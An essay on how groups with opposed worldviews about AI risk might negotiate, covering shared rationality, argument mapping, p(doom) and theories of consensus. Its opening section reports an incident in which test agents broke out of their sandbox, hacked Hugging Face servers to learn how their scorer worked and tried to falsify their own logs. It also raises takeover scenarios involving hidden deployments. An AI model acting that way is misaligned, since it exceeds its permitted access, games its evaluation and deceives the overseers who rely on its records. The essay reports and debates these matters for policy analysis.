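# Negotiating about advanced AI across divergent worldviews

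## Who disagrees about advanced AI, and what shared rationality means

People disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. The dispute divides people in the companies that build the systems, and in universities, churches, political movements and governments. It affects decisions that none of these groups can make alone, such as whether to slow development, who may inspect the developers, and who pays for damage. Often they disagree not only about the size of the danger but also about what counts as evidence, how to think about a future nobody has observed, and what matters most. It is an open question whether groups so far apart can still reach agreements.

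In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that take a series of actions toward a goal with little human involvement, on cybersecurity tasks. It expected each agent to work alone inside a sandbox, a computing environment walled off from the rest of the network, but the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, reports that more than 1,200 agents were involved and that roughly 700 of them broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, examine the records for six days. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, they found that the agents could already reverse-engineer every answer in the test before the break-in began. Most of the agents that attacked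 Hugging Face were looking for details of the automated scorer, which they thought was checking how they had got their answers. Agents also tried to falsify the logs of their own actions, but mostly failed.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, concluded that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She argued that another jump of that size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company, and she thought frontier agents would probably be capable of this within six months. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, treats the same events as primarily a security failure. OpenAI had neglected known precautions that would have stopped the attack. The agents were also bad at hiding their traces, and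 the public learned about them while they were still far from causing serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan count this as evidence for their "continuity hypothesis", roughly the view that trouble becomes visible well before it becomes catastrophic.

Both sides have the same facts. The clumsy log tampering reassures Kapoor and Narayanan, while Platformer takes it as a sign that later agents could succeed and leave nobody able to reconstruct what happened. Both sides have also revised their views. Cotra describes how the investigation overturned her earlier picture of the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan kept their framework but admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at cyberattack.

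### The groups

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most people who think AI might cause one would call themselves advocates of AI safety, not "doomers", as Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* points out. They fear that companies will build AI systems they cannot control, probably soon after building one that matches people at everything. Few of them claim certainty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told Borel and Rothschild (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, that he put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 20% and the chance of some catastrophe at about 70%. Many work in the industry, and in July 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies asked the US government to plan for a coordinated slowdown. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) separately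 lists effective altruists, whose movement is concerned with humanity's long-term welfare and funds much of the research on these risks.

The definition of catastrophe matters. A forecasting study described in Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* counted only extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below one million, or world output below $1 trillion, for a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under machines they can never again overrule would fall outside that definition, though many of the people most worried about AI would call it a catastrophe.

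Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as a normal technology, dislike being called sceptics. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a long causal chain separates a more capable system from its consequences. Benefits and harms arise when people use AI, so firms, regulators and users have many chances to intervene. They think this would remain true even of AI that improved its own design.

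The group usually called AI ethics sees the urgent harms as those already happening, namely biased hiring and face-recognition systems, mass surveillance, exploitation of workers, environmental damage from data centres, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the faults of language models, is among its best-known voices. Some in the group think talk of extinction distracts from what companies should answer for today. Olson makes a similar argument about the July incident. She objects to a popular account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which describes agents that "sacrificed" themselves and joined a "conspiracy", because such words draw attention away from people at OpenAI who had seen warning signs months earlier and failed to act. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further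 and blames the panic on commentators who accepted the industry's claims about how powerful its agents are.

Accelerationists think that delaying AI does more harm than good. They expect AI to speed up medicine, raise living standards and take over dangerous work, and Prospect reports their argument that we owe faster progress to future generations. On that view, a pause also harms people, although nobody can identify them. The investor Marc Andreessen is the most prominent accelerationist. An overlapping group, which Texas Public Radio calls the tech right, adds that regulation would let China overtake the United States.

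Religious and civic groups often start from human dignity or from work. Leo XIV (2026) devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. Lamb (2026), in *Pope Leo warns of AI fueling warfare in first major theological document*, reports that he demanded that control of AI not remain with "a few", that the technology protect jobs, and that governments provide strong laws and independent oversight. Secular campaigners can form unlikely alliances. In September 2026 the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and the populist strategist Steve Bannon both called for heavy restrictions at the same Washington conference, though Sanders wanted a treaty with China and Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI altogether.

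Governments often see AI as a national security issue. In a September 2026 post, the US Defense Department declared, in a sentence aimed at effective altruists, "The United States will continue to be AI DOMINANT!" Officials who think this way see coming second as the danger to avoid. A government whose economy has so far gained little from AI may care more about access to it, and may see a proposal to slow AI development as a proposal to keep things as they are.

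These positions can change, and a single organisation may contain opposing ones. OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July letter on a slowdown. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped found a political fund that campaigns against supporters of regulation. He has since backed out of a second $25 million donation, according to a New York Times headline cited by Shapira in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

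### Five parts of shared rationality

A worldview is a connected set of assumptions about how the world works, what counts as evidence and what matters, which a person uses to interpret new facts. Kapoor and Narayanan add vocabulary and methods to the list, and stress that the elements reinforce one another, so that two contradictory worldviews can each look almost self-evident to the people who hold them. Their example is an exchange with Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI could lead to human extinction by the mid-2030s. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting political events. Alexander replied that evolution had no reason to make human brains as good at forecasting as possible. But Kapoor and Narayanan meant the ability of people using tools, including AI, which depends little on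 the limits of the brain, so each side had answered a claim the other had not made.

It is useful to treat "shared rationality" as an overlap in five things: standards of evidence, starting probabilities, ways of reasoning, values, and rules of honest discussion. Two groups may lack any one of these while sharing the others.

Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, lack a common standard of evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), *Why They Disagree* (2025)

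 breaks the arguments of both men into separate claims and traces the gap between them to two roots. Andreessen says that arguments for existential risk contain nothing testable and contradict themselves. Yudkowsky offers a chain of causes: developers train AI on machines connected to the internet, security has holes in both its software and its people, and a sufficiently intelligent system could get out through them. The July incident supplied a real case of agents getting out, and it has not settled the matter. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* asks how far such incidents support the stronger claim that capable systems may become difficult to control, and people who disagree about what a test would look like will answer differently.

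People who agree on how strong the evidence is can still disagree because they started with different probabilities. In the study that Vox describes, the worried group began with a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group with 0.1%. Suppose both accept that some new finding is ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies each group's odds by ten. The worried group's odds rise from 1:3 to 10:3, or a probability of about 77%. The sceptics' probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. Both groups have reasoned correctly, and they still disagree about what to do. Theorists often rule this out by assuming a common prior, meaning that people would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. Where that assumption holds, people who disagree can infer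 that each knows something the other doesn't, and pooling their information should close the gap. It is doubtful that the assumption holds in disputes about AI.

Some people would refuse the exercise altogether. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages guesswork. This is a disagreement about how to reason, as is the dispute over scenarios. The team behind *AI 2027* has pressed Kapoor and Narayanan to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, and considers their refusal a weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview, because human choices could lead to very different futures.

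Differences in values would remain even if people agreed on all the facts. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Pope Leo XIV calls for AI to be ‘disarmed’ in first encyclical* reports Leo's position that it is "not permissible" to hand lethal or irreversible decisions to artificial systems. A military planner who proved that an automated weapon killed fewer bystanders would not have addressed Leo's objection to handing over the decision.

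In an honest discussion, each side should accept the other's stated reasons as the real ones until it has cause to doubt them. Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that accelerationists call the other side a "cult" and a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Andreessen has accused people who fear the pace of AI of wanting "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death". On the other side, Platformer labelled sceptical reactions to the July incident "denialism". Suspicion is sometimes reasonable because a great deal of money is at stake, and Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. But the charge that warnings are marketing looks weak. Big Technology observes that the warnings invite pauses and hearings that could cost the companies revenue and hurt their stock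 market listings. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) finds the evidence for superhuman AI flimsy but still describes the people worried about it as well-meaning experts rather than frauds.

### What talking requires, and what bargaining requires

In a dialogue, each side tries to understand what the other thinks and why. This requires sincere answers and some patience, but neither side has to change its mind. Borel and Rothschild brought Kokotajlo and Narayanan together on those terms, looking for common ground without trying to force agreement. Kapoor and Narayanan say they had held eight to ten moderated conversations in a year, and that these worked better for them than written rebuttals. They also credit Alexander with good faith, even where they think he misread them. The two camps have since worked on a joint text.

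Deliberation is structured discussion in which participants give reasons and may revise their views. They need to agree enough about evidence and reasoning that one person's reason can count as a reason for another. Persuasion, the attempt to change someone else's mind, requires less of the speaker, who may not intend to change their own. It depends on the listener already accepting some kind of evidence that the speaker can supply.

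Bargaining means reaching terms that each party prefers to having no agreement, whether or not anyone changes their mind. For example, a developer might put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and a campaign group might put it at 25%. The group could agree to drop its demand for a pause if the developer lets in outside inspectors. The developer would then keep working and the group would learn what goes on in the laboratory, without either changing its estimate.

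If so, bargaining may need much less than shared rationality. At a minimum, each side seems to need to recognise an offer, roughly predict what the other will do with and without a deal, and observe whether a promise is kept. None of these is trivial with AI. When people at the leading companies proposed a slowdown, investors did not see it as a genuine proposal and dismissed it as an attempt to capture the regulators. Kapoor and Narayanan study these companies closely, but they admit they mispredicted the companies' conduct on basic precautions. Checking whether promises are kept may be hardest. No law required OpenAI to publish as much as it did about July, and the outside investigators used an OpenAI model to help read the transcripts and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

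The claim that these three conditions are enough needs testing. Talks that collapsed with all three in place would count against it, and agreements that held without one of them would suggest that even this short list is longer than it needs to be. If a condition is missing, it is most likely good faith. A party convinced that the other side is a front for somebody's commercial interests may understand an offer and still treat it as a trick.

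## Finding out what a disagreement is about

Anyone who brings such groups together first needs to find out what they disagree about. A position on AI usually rests on several kinds of premise, such as definitions, factual claims, forecasts, causal claims and value judgments. *Why They Disagree* pairs these with different remedies. If two people use a word differently, translating between the two uses may be enough. If they disagree about facts, someone can collect data. If they disagree about causes, they need a test whose result would favour one belief over the other. If their values differ, more information is unlikely to help, and they may have to bargain. Disagreements about forecasts can be settled conclusively only by waiting, but the two sides can agree on early signs to look for.

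Suppose the claim is "frontier training should be slowed". "Frontier" may mean the few most capable models, or any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. "Slowed" may mean a ban on larger training runs, a limit on how fast they grow, or an inspection before each one. Two people can disagree about the sentence and still want the same policy. The relevant facts include how fast models are improving and how much of the improvement comes from larger training runs.

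The main causal question is whether slower training would make anyone safer. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt it because they think the risks arise when people deploy AI, and a US official may believe a slowdown would only help China catch up. The forecasting question is whether an uncontrollable system will arrive soon enough for a slowdown to matter. People who agree on both questions can still disagree about how much medical progress people alive today should give up to make a catastrophe less likely.

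A convener can find out which premise matters most by removing premises one at a time. For example, the convener might ask the official to suppose that China had accepted the same limits and that inspectors could confirm it. If the official would then support a slowdown, the objection was about the slowdown's effect on the race with China. If not, the objection rests on something else, and the convener can try the next premise.

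### Sorting a whole debate

The management scholars Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong did this sorting on a large scale in *Why They Disagree*. They used the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose interviews with researchers, executives and other public figures often last two to three hours. The paper's September 2026 version covers 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.

Language models did most of the analysis. They divided the transcripts by topic and summarised what each speaker said. Two models then independently extracted the speaker's conclusions and premises from the summaries, and a third chose the better result or combined the two. The models labelled each premise by type and recorded how the premises fitted together. They also added unstated premises that the argument needed. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one of these added premises. Speakers nearly always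 stated their facts and forecasts, but they left about 40% of their definitions and value judgements unstated, perhaps because they thought them obvious. A convener should therefore ask about definitions and values even when nobody has raised them.

The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and had the models judge whether one person could consistently hold both. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk, 37% of the pairs on employment, and 26% of those on human relationships, such as friendships with AI companions. In most of the pairs about employment, both conclusions can be true, so a convener who asks those optimists and pessimists to debate each other may be creating a dispute they do not have.

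Where two arguments did conflict, the models looked for "root" disagreements, which do not depend on any other. Settling a root disagreement would also resolve those that derive from it. On existential risk and employment, the roots were mainly causal premises and forecasts. In an earlier version of the study, which had a smaller set of conclusions, causal premises were at the root of about 37% of the disagreements about existential risk, forecasts 27%, current facts 19%, definitions 17% and values about 1%. Values and definitions had a larger role in the debate about relationships.

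Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers catastrophic risks from AI manageable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks that nobody can keep a superintelligent system under control permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. In the models' analysis, their dispute comes down to three questions: whether capabilities will grow gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could counter rogue ones, and whether the history of defences catching up with new technologies applies to a danger that allows no second chance. They also argue over whether AI is like a jet engine, which decades of small improvements made safe, or a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible to build. That argument depends on the first question, whether capabilities will grow gradually.

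The other comparison is between Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion app Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman accepts Kuyda's evidence that her product reduces loneliness, but questions whether relief from an artificial partner is the benefit people should be measuring.

To check the sorting, two doctoral students reviewed the arguments that models had extracted from 30 summaries. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments, and they found some that the models had missed. After revisions, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation in June 2026. These results are reassuring about the extraction, but the students compared the arguments with summaries that models had written, so they could have missed errors in the summaries. The evidence for the later steps, in which models find and classify disagreements, is mainly how often the models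 agreed with one another. On existential risk, the two models placed a conflict at exactly the same point in about 60% of cases.

The classification also depends on the procedure. The earlier version allowed only one root per pair and traced the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy to a factual question, whether people can control AI by design. The current version uses the same two interviews but finds three roots and classifies the dispute as one about causes and forecasts.

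The scheme also has no separate category for disputes about standards of evidence, a limitation acknowledged in the study's supplement. It therefore splits Andreessen's complaint that arguments for existential risk are untestable into a fact (the arguments lack testable hypotheses), a definition (untestable claims are not science) and a value (extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof). A convener who relied on these labels could miss that he is making a single objection about evidence.

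The podcast's guests are a narrow sample. In the earlier version, academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk, about 88% were men, and few came from government. A bishop or a trade unionist might have raised other objections. Guests also talked to a host rather than to their opponents, who might have conceded a point or cleared up a misunderstanding. The reasons people give in public may differ from the ones that convinced them. Values played a small role on the podcast, but they may matter more in negotiations, because negotiators have to agree on who makes sacrifices and how much, which the guests did not.

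The Forecasting Research Institute's study of opposed forecasters found that values were not the main source of disagreement. In a dispute about existential risk, it seems reasonable to start with causes and forecasts, and to expect values to matter more once the talks turn to policy.

### Whether worldviews come apart

Sorting assumes that a convener can examine a worldview's premises separately. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to doubt this in their guide in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they argue that a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027* is very hard to find because each is a coherent account of how technology affects society. Someone who combines parts of both risks contradicting themselves. They add that if they are mistaken, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale" than slightly wrong.

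They also think each worldview is hard to understand from inside the other. A reader who interprets a single statement through their own assumptions, ignoring the premises behind it, will find the opponent clueless. One of their examples is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own design. Alexander considers this a crux, a question whose answer would substantially change his view of the larger dispute, and he was surprised that they hardly mentioned it. They said little about it because they think the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology, so a better design cannot remove them.

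The claim that there is no middle ground seems too strong, partly because of their own concessions. Their economic claim is that obstacles such as regulation and slow institutions will delay AI's effects. Their safety claim is that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. They say that a reader can coherently accept one claim without the other, and the two do rest on largely different arguments. Someone could therefore expect slow economic change and still fear losing control of AI, which looks like a middle position. They also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. They say that recursive self-improvement is not a crux for them, but this concession comes close to making it one.

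Sorting helps with another of their examples, the argument over how fast AI is spreading. They report that each camp has grown more certain as data have come in. This fits poorly with the finding that podcast guests rarely disagreed about current facts, though interview guests seldom have to defend their figures. But part of the argument is about definitions. People who call adoption rapid often count everyone who has access to a product, while Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how many people use it, for how long and for what. They note that nearly a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Both descriptions can be accurate, and once the two camps agree on what to count, much of the remaining disagreement is about measurement.

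Their other claim, that understanding is difficult, is better supported, although the evidence is mostly the participants' own accounts. The two camps' joint text suggests that the difficulty is not absolute. Kokotajlo made predictions in 2021 that proved very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he conceded in a conversation with one of them.

### What a single probability hides

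People often summarise their view of AI risk in one number, the probability of doom or "p(doom)". These numbers are quick to compare, but each combines premises that a convener needs to keep apart. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes asking separately about the evidence for a catastrophe and the evidence against it.

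Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. One of the three visible sides has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling one. But only one side out of six is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of just 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star. Here it is 4/6, because two sides are known to be blank and the other four could all have stars. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance about the hidden sides, and it closes once someone has seen them all.

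The same approach divides an expert's view of catastrophe into three shares that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*), and ignorance. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is 1 − *N*, and Lohn calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*). He applies this to the worried and sceptical forecasters whose estimates were 25% and 0.1%. These are shares they might have had:

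| Group | Certain it will happen (Belief) | Certain it will not | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Worried | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

The probabilities differ by a factor of 250, yet both groups see equally little evidence that a catastrophe will happen. They differ in how much evidence they see against it and in how much they do not know. A convener who spent the day on arguments for catastrophe would be discussing the one thing they agree on. Lohn does not claim that the real groups were like this. From the reasons they gave, he expects that the worried group had a high *C* and the sceptics a high *N*, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

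Belief and Plausibility work as lower and upper bounds on the probability for the die, but Lohn warns that this interpretation can fail when sources conflict. Combining experts is also difficult. Suppose that two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.32. If both are certain that the rest points to no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 0.03 or 0.042, depending on the rule for handling conflict. These assumptions change the answer about tenfold, and some of the rules can produce paradoxes.

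A Bayesian, who expresses all uncertainty as probabilities, would reply that a single number does no harm if people also say what would change it. Suppose someone gives each hidden side of the die an even chance of having a star. The chance of rolling a star is then 2.5/6, or about 42%. Turning over one hidden side would raise it to 50% or lower it to 33%. If all six sides were visible, looking again would not change the number. How far new information would move the estimate therefore shows how much is still unknown. The Bayesian could add that decisions require a number, because a person offered a bet on the star has to take it or refuse it, and a range from 17% to 67% is often too wide to decide by.

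Lohn objects that this kind of structure is rarely justified. Nothing about the die supports an even chance for the hidden sides. He acknowledges that people have more practice with probabilities and may estimate them more accurately, but he cares more about communicating the risk clearly. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of Belief and Plausibility, still calls them a "rich language for describing the evidence gathered". A convener doesn't have to take sides. It is easy to ask how strong the evidence is in each direction, and a Bayesian can answer too. The rules for combining the answers look much less useful in a negotiation.

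### Checking the diagnosis

One way to check a diagnosis is to ask each side to state the other's case, which should include the conclusion, the main premises and any unspoken ones. The other side corrects the statement and the first speaker tries again until the other side accepts it. Then they swap roles. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport recommended a similar procedure in 1960. If Alexander had tried this with Narayanan and Kapoor, they could have told him at once that their claim about human forecasters was not about biology.

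Summaries of a worldview by people who don't hold it often fall short. The blog post *On different worldviews*, whose author admits to leaning towards the normal-technology camp, describes that view as something like a null hypothesis. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept this description, since they call their own claim very weak. The post says that in the other worldview AI "becomes the centre of the universe". The *AI 2027* team would probably want that phrase replaced with their reasons for expecting rapid progress.

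Even if people accept a summary of their position, the diagnosis of the disagreement may be wrong. The person summarizing can repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and a lobbyist may approve a statement of reasons that are not the real ones. People may also reject a fair summary because it exposes a weak premise.

A wrong diagnosis usually becomes apparent when the parties settle the supposed root of their dispute and the dispute continues. If both sides accept new data and neither changes position, they were probably not disagreeing about the facts. If they agree on a definition and continue the same argument in different words, the definition was not the problem. It therefore helps to write down in advance which other disagreements should disappear once the supposed root is settled. If LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed on how gradually capabilities will grow and still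 argued just as hard about safeguards, the models would have picked the wrong root.

Mistaking a disagreement about values for one about facts, or the reverse, can do harm. A better trial of Replika's effect on loneliness would not answer Huberman, who already accepts that it helps. Bargaining also doesn't settle a causal question. If one party thinks slower training prevents a catastrophe and the other thinks it hands control to a more reckless rival, they could agree to slow by half as much without learning whether the policy makes people safer.

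## Deciding what kind of agreement to aim for

A convener who knows what a dispute is about still has to decide how much agreement to seek. Suppose a developer, an AI safety group, a church and a trade union are discussing whether outside inspectors should examine the most capable models before release. They might all support inspection for the same reasons. They might all support it on principle, but for different reasons. They might stay divided about inspection and agree only on which concerns and proposals deserve a hearing. Or they might accept inspection because each expects to do worse without a deal. Political philosophers have defended all four outcomes and disagree about which would last.

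### Four possible aims

The most demanding aim is agreement on reasons. Its best-known defender was the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1998), who held that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a properly conducted discussion. He thought that anyone who argues seriously thereby accepts some rules, such as answering objections with reasons rather than threats. A consensus in his sense convinces everyone for the same reasons, whereas a compromise can satisfy people for different ones. In the inspection case, either the developer or the safety group would have to accept the other's view of the danger. That requires a good deal of shared rationality, at least by the end of the discussion.

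Such an agreement should be very stable, since nobody who signed it would privately think it mistaken, but the signatories might still fail to act on it. Habermas conceded that there is "no direct route from discursively achieved consensus to action". A company could sincerely agree that inspection is right and still skip it when a rival is about to release a better model. Habermas also accepted bargaining where people have no hope of a rational consensus, provided that they could all justify the procedure.

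In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) described an agreement in which people with opposed doctrines endorse the same principles, each seeing them as right from within their own doctrine. His model case has three parties. One holds a religious faith that teaches toleration, another holds a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, and the third supports the political principles without deriving them from any wider doctrine.

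Rawls proposed testing an agreement's stability by asking whether each party would keep supporting the terms if it became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so either would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough. A convener can ask a developer or a government the same question. A company that would drop inspections once it had a two-year lead over its rivals doesn't accept the principle behind them.

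Some of the conditions are hard to meet in a dispute about AI. Rawls considered agreement on principles worthless without agreement on how to assess evidence, and he wanted to rely on common sense and on science that nobody seriously disputes. The science on whether a model could deceive its inspectors is still disputed. He also warned that elaborate, speculative calculations make people with conflicting interests suspicious of one another, even when those making the calculations are sincere. Estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 are calculations of this sort, and the people who would lose from a slowdown tend to distrust them.

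People who think one question outweighs everything else present a further difficulty. Rawls's example is someone who believes that the salvation of a whole people justifies civil strife. Others may then have to deny the claim openly, even though the aim was to avoid taking sides on such doctrines. Someone who is sure that a particular training run will kill everyone presents much the same problem. The other parties can't treat that belief as a private matter, because accepting it would settle the policy.

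Rawls wrote about the basic institutions of a constitutional democracy. He left relations between states for later, and he listed the use of nuclear weapons among the questions that cannot be taken out of politics. For AI, an overlapping consensus therefore seems more likely on broad principles, such as that a person must answer for what a machine does, than on the details of an inspection scheme.

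Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, doubt that it would extend even that far in a deeply divided society. They point out that the standard examples of people who support toleration for different reasons are nearly all liberals of some kind. They propose "meta-consensus" instead, an agreement about the disagreement. People may accept a disputed value as legitimate without putting it first, accept a disputed belief as credible without sharing it, or agree on what the options are without agreeing which is best.

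Their hardest case is a dialogue on HIV and AIDS policy in Colorado among 60 to 70 people, including gay activists, people with AIDS and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. One activist refused to continue unless the group stopped treating AIDS as a moral issue, but the Christians saw it as entirely a moral issue. Everyone wanted less suffering and death, but this did not resolve the impasse. According to Dryzek and Niemeyer, progress came when each side realised that it would not change the other's values, and accepted that prevention had to suit communities with a range of moral views. The participants then consented to moral education in schools and to sexually explicit material for the gay community, although each measure remained objectionable to one side. Afterwards, an argument about whether being gay is a choice threatened to get out of hand, and the mediator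 suggested that everyone go home.

This is one case, and part of the account comes from the mediator, but it fits arguments about AI. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction is unacceptable, and that has not brought them closer on policy. A convener probably gains very little by starting with getting everyone to affirm that extinction would be bad.

Agreement on the options has a more technical benefit, because majority voting can otherwise go in circles. Suppose three equally large groups rank a pause, inspections and no new limits:

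| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | Pause | Inspections | No limits |
| Trade unionists | Inspections | No limits | Pause |
| Developers | No limits | Pause | Inspections |

Two groups out of three prefer a pause to inspections, two prefer inspections to no limits, and two prefer no limits to a pause. Whichever option wins, a majority would rather have another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result. This cycle arises because the developers rank inspections last. They might prefer a pause because it binds their rivals too, while inspectors could leak their secrets. If all three groups judged the options by how strict the limits were, the developers would move inspections into second place, and inspections would beat both alternatives. Social choice theorists call such rankings "single-peaked", meaning that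 each group has a favourite point on a common scale and likes options less the further they lie from it.

Agreeing on what the options are doesn't necessarily lead a group to choose the middle one. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a jury of twelve Australian citizens who considered five plans for a road through a rainforest, ranging from sealing it to closing it. At first, no plan was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted the road closed, and the jury saw the real choice as between closing it and the other four plans.

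People can reach meta-consensus without giving up their own beliefs or values, but they must accept their opponents' as legitimate, and some have reasons to refuse. Dryzek and Niemeyer acknowledge that accepting racist values as legitimate too early could have weakened the campaign against racial discrimination. Critics who think talk of extinction distracts from present harms might object to treating it as legitimate for similar reasons. Powerful groups can also manipulate what counts as credible, as fossil fuel companies did when they financed doubt about climate change. Dryzek and Niemeyer would exclude any claim supported only by research that partisans fund or carry out. Applied strictly to AI, their rule would exclude much of what is known about the newest models, because the developers run many of the tests and hold the records. Meta-consensus on AI therefore depends a good deal on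 outside examiners, such as those who studied OpenAI's logs in July.

The least demanding aim is a modus vivendi, terms of coexistence that each party keeps because they serve it for now. The philosopher John Gray, an interpreter of Isaiah Berlin, favours this for people whose values conflict. Berlin held that there are many basic values and no common scale for measuring them all. If Berlin was right, the shared principles people look for may not exist, and peaceful coexistence is worth having without them.

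For Rawls, the typical modus vivendi is a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Each side must see that it would not gain by breaking the treaty, after accounting for the damage to its reputation, and must know that the other side sees this too. They do not have to respect each other's reasons. The weakness is that either side may break the treaty when circumstances change. With AI, circumstances could change quickly, because the party that pulls ahead in capability may also no longer need the deal.

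A modus vivendi can grow into a shared principle. After the Reformation, people at first accepted toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil war. Rawls suggests that most people hold their doctrines loosely enough to value an arrangement that works before deciding whether it fits those doctrines. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise the doctrine. Trust also grows as each side sees the other keep its word. But Rawls says this happens "gradually over generations". If Cotra is right to think in months, nobody can count on a modus vivendi becoming a shared principle in time.

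The four aims have no strict order, and parties can reach one without another. Two governments could keep a treaty while each regards the other's values as illegitimate, which would be a modus vivendi without meta-consensus. Citizens could agree on which values and options are legitimate and still have to vote on what to do. Members of a group can also sign a common text for different reasons and never ask whether those reasons are principled. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement.

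### Whether argument can fail altogether

All the aims above a modus vivendi depend to some extent on people giving one another reasons. The philosopher Robert Fogelin (2005) argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, that people cannot do this in some disputes. His first example is two people planning a shopping trip. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other wants to go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream won't melt. They can argue because they agree on a great deal that neither mentions, such as where the shops are and that fresh fish is better than rotten fish. People in such arguments also agree on how to settle questions of fact. For example, two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit look in the record book.

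Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when people's background commitments clash. Both sides may be unbiased, consistent and precise, and they may accept all the same facts. One of his examples is the dispute over racial quotas. Opponents assume that only individuals can have moral claims, so they think a quota is unfair to a person who never discriminated against anyone. Supporters assume that one social group can have a claim against another. Historical records and statistics can't settle which assumption is right. Debating the assumptions directly doesn't help either, because each belongs to a system of beliefs, models and habits that support one another. Fogelin concludes that the conditions for having an argument at all are missing, so only persuasion by other means remains. He takes the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist, and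 asked whether we could call that wrong without assuming our own standards.

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre reached a related view through the history of ethics. Dryzek and Niemeyer summarise him as claiming that conceptions of justice and rationality both belong to particular traditions. If so, two traditions may share no neutral standard by which either could show the other to be irrational.

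Parts of the AI dispute look deep, in the sense that the two sides share no source that could settle them. Andreessen and Yudkowsky, for example, have no such source that both would accept, and a better-written version of either man's argument would not supply one.

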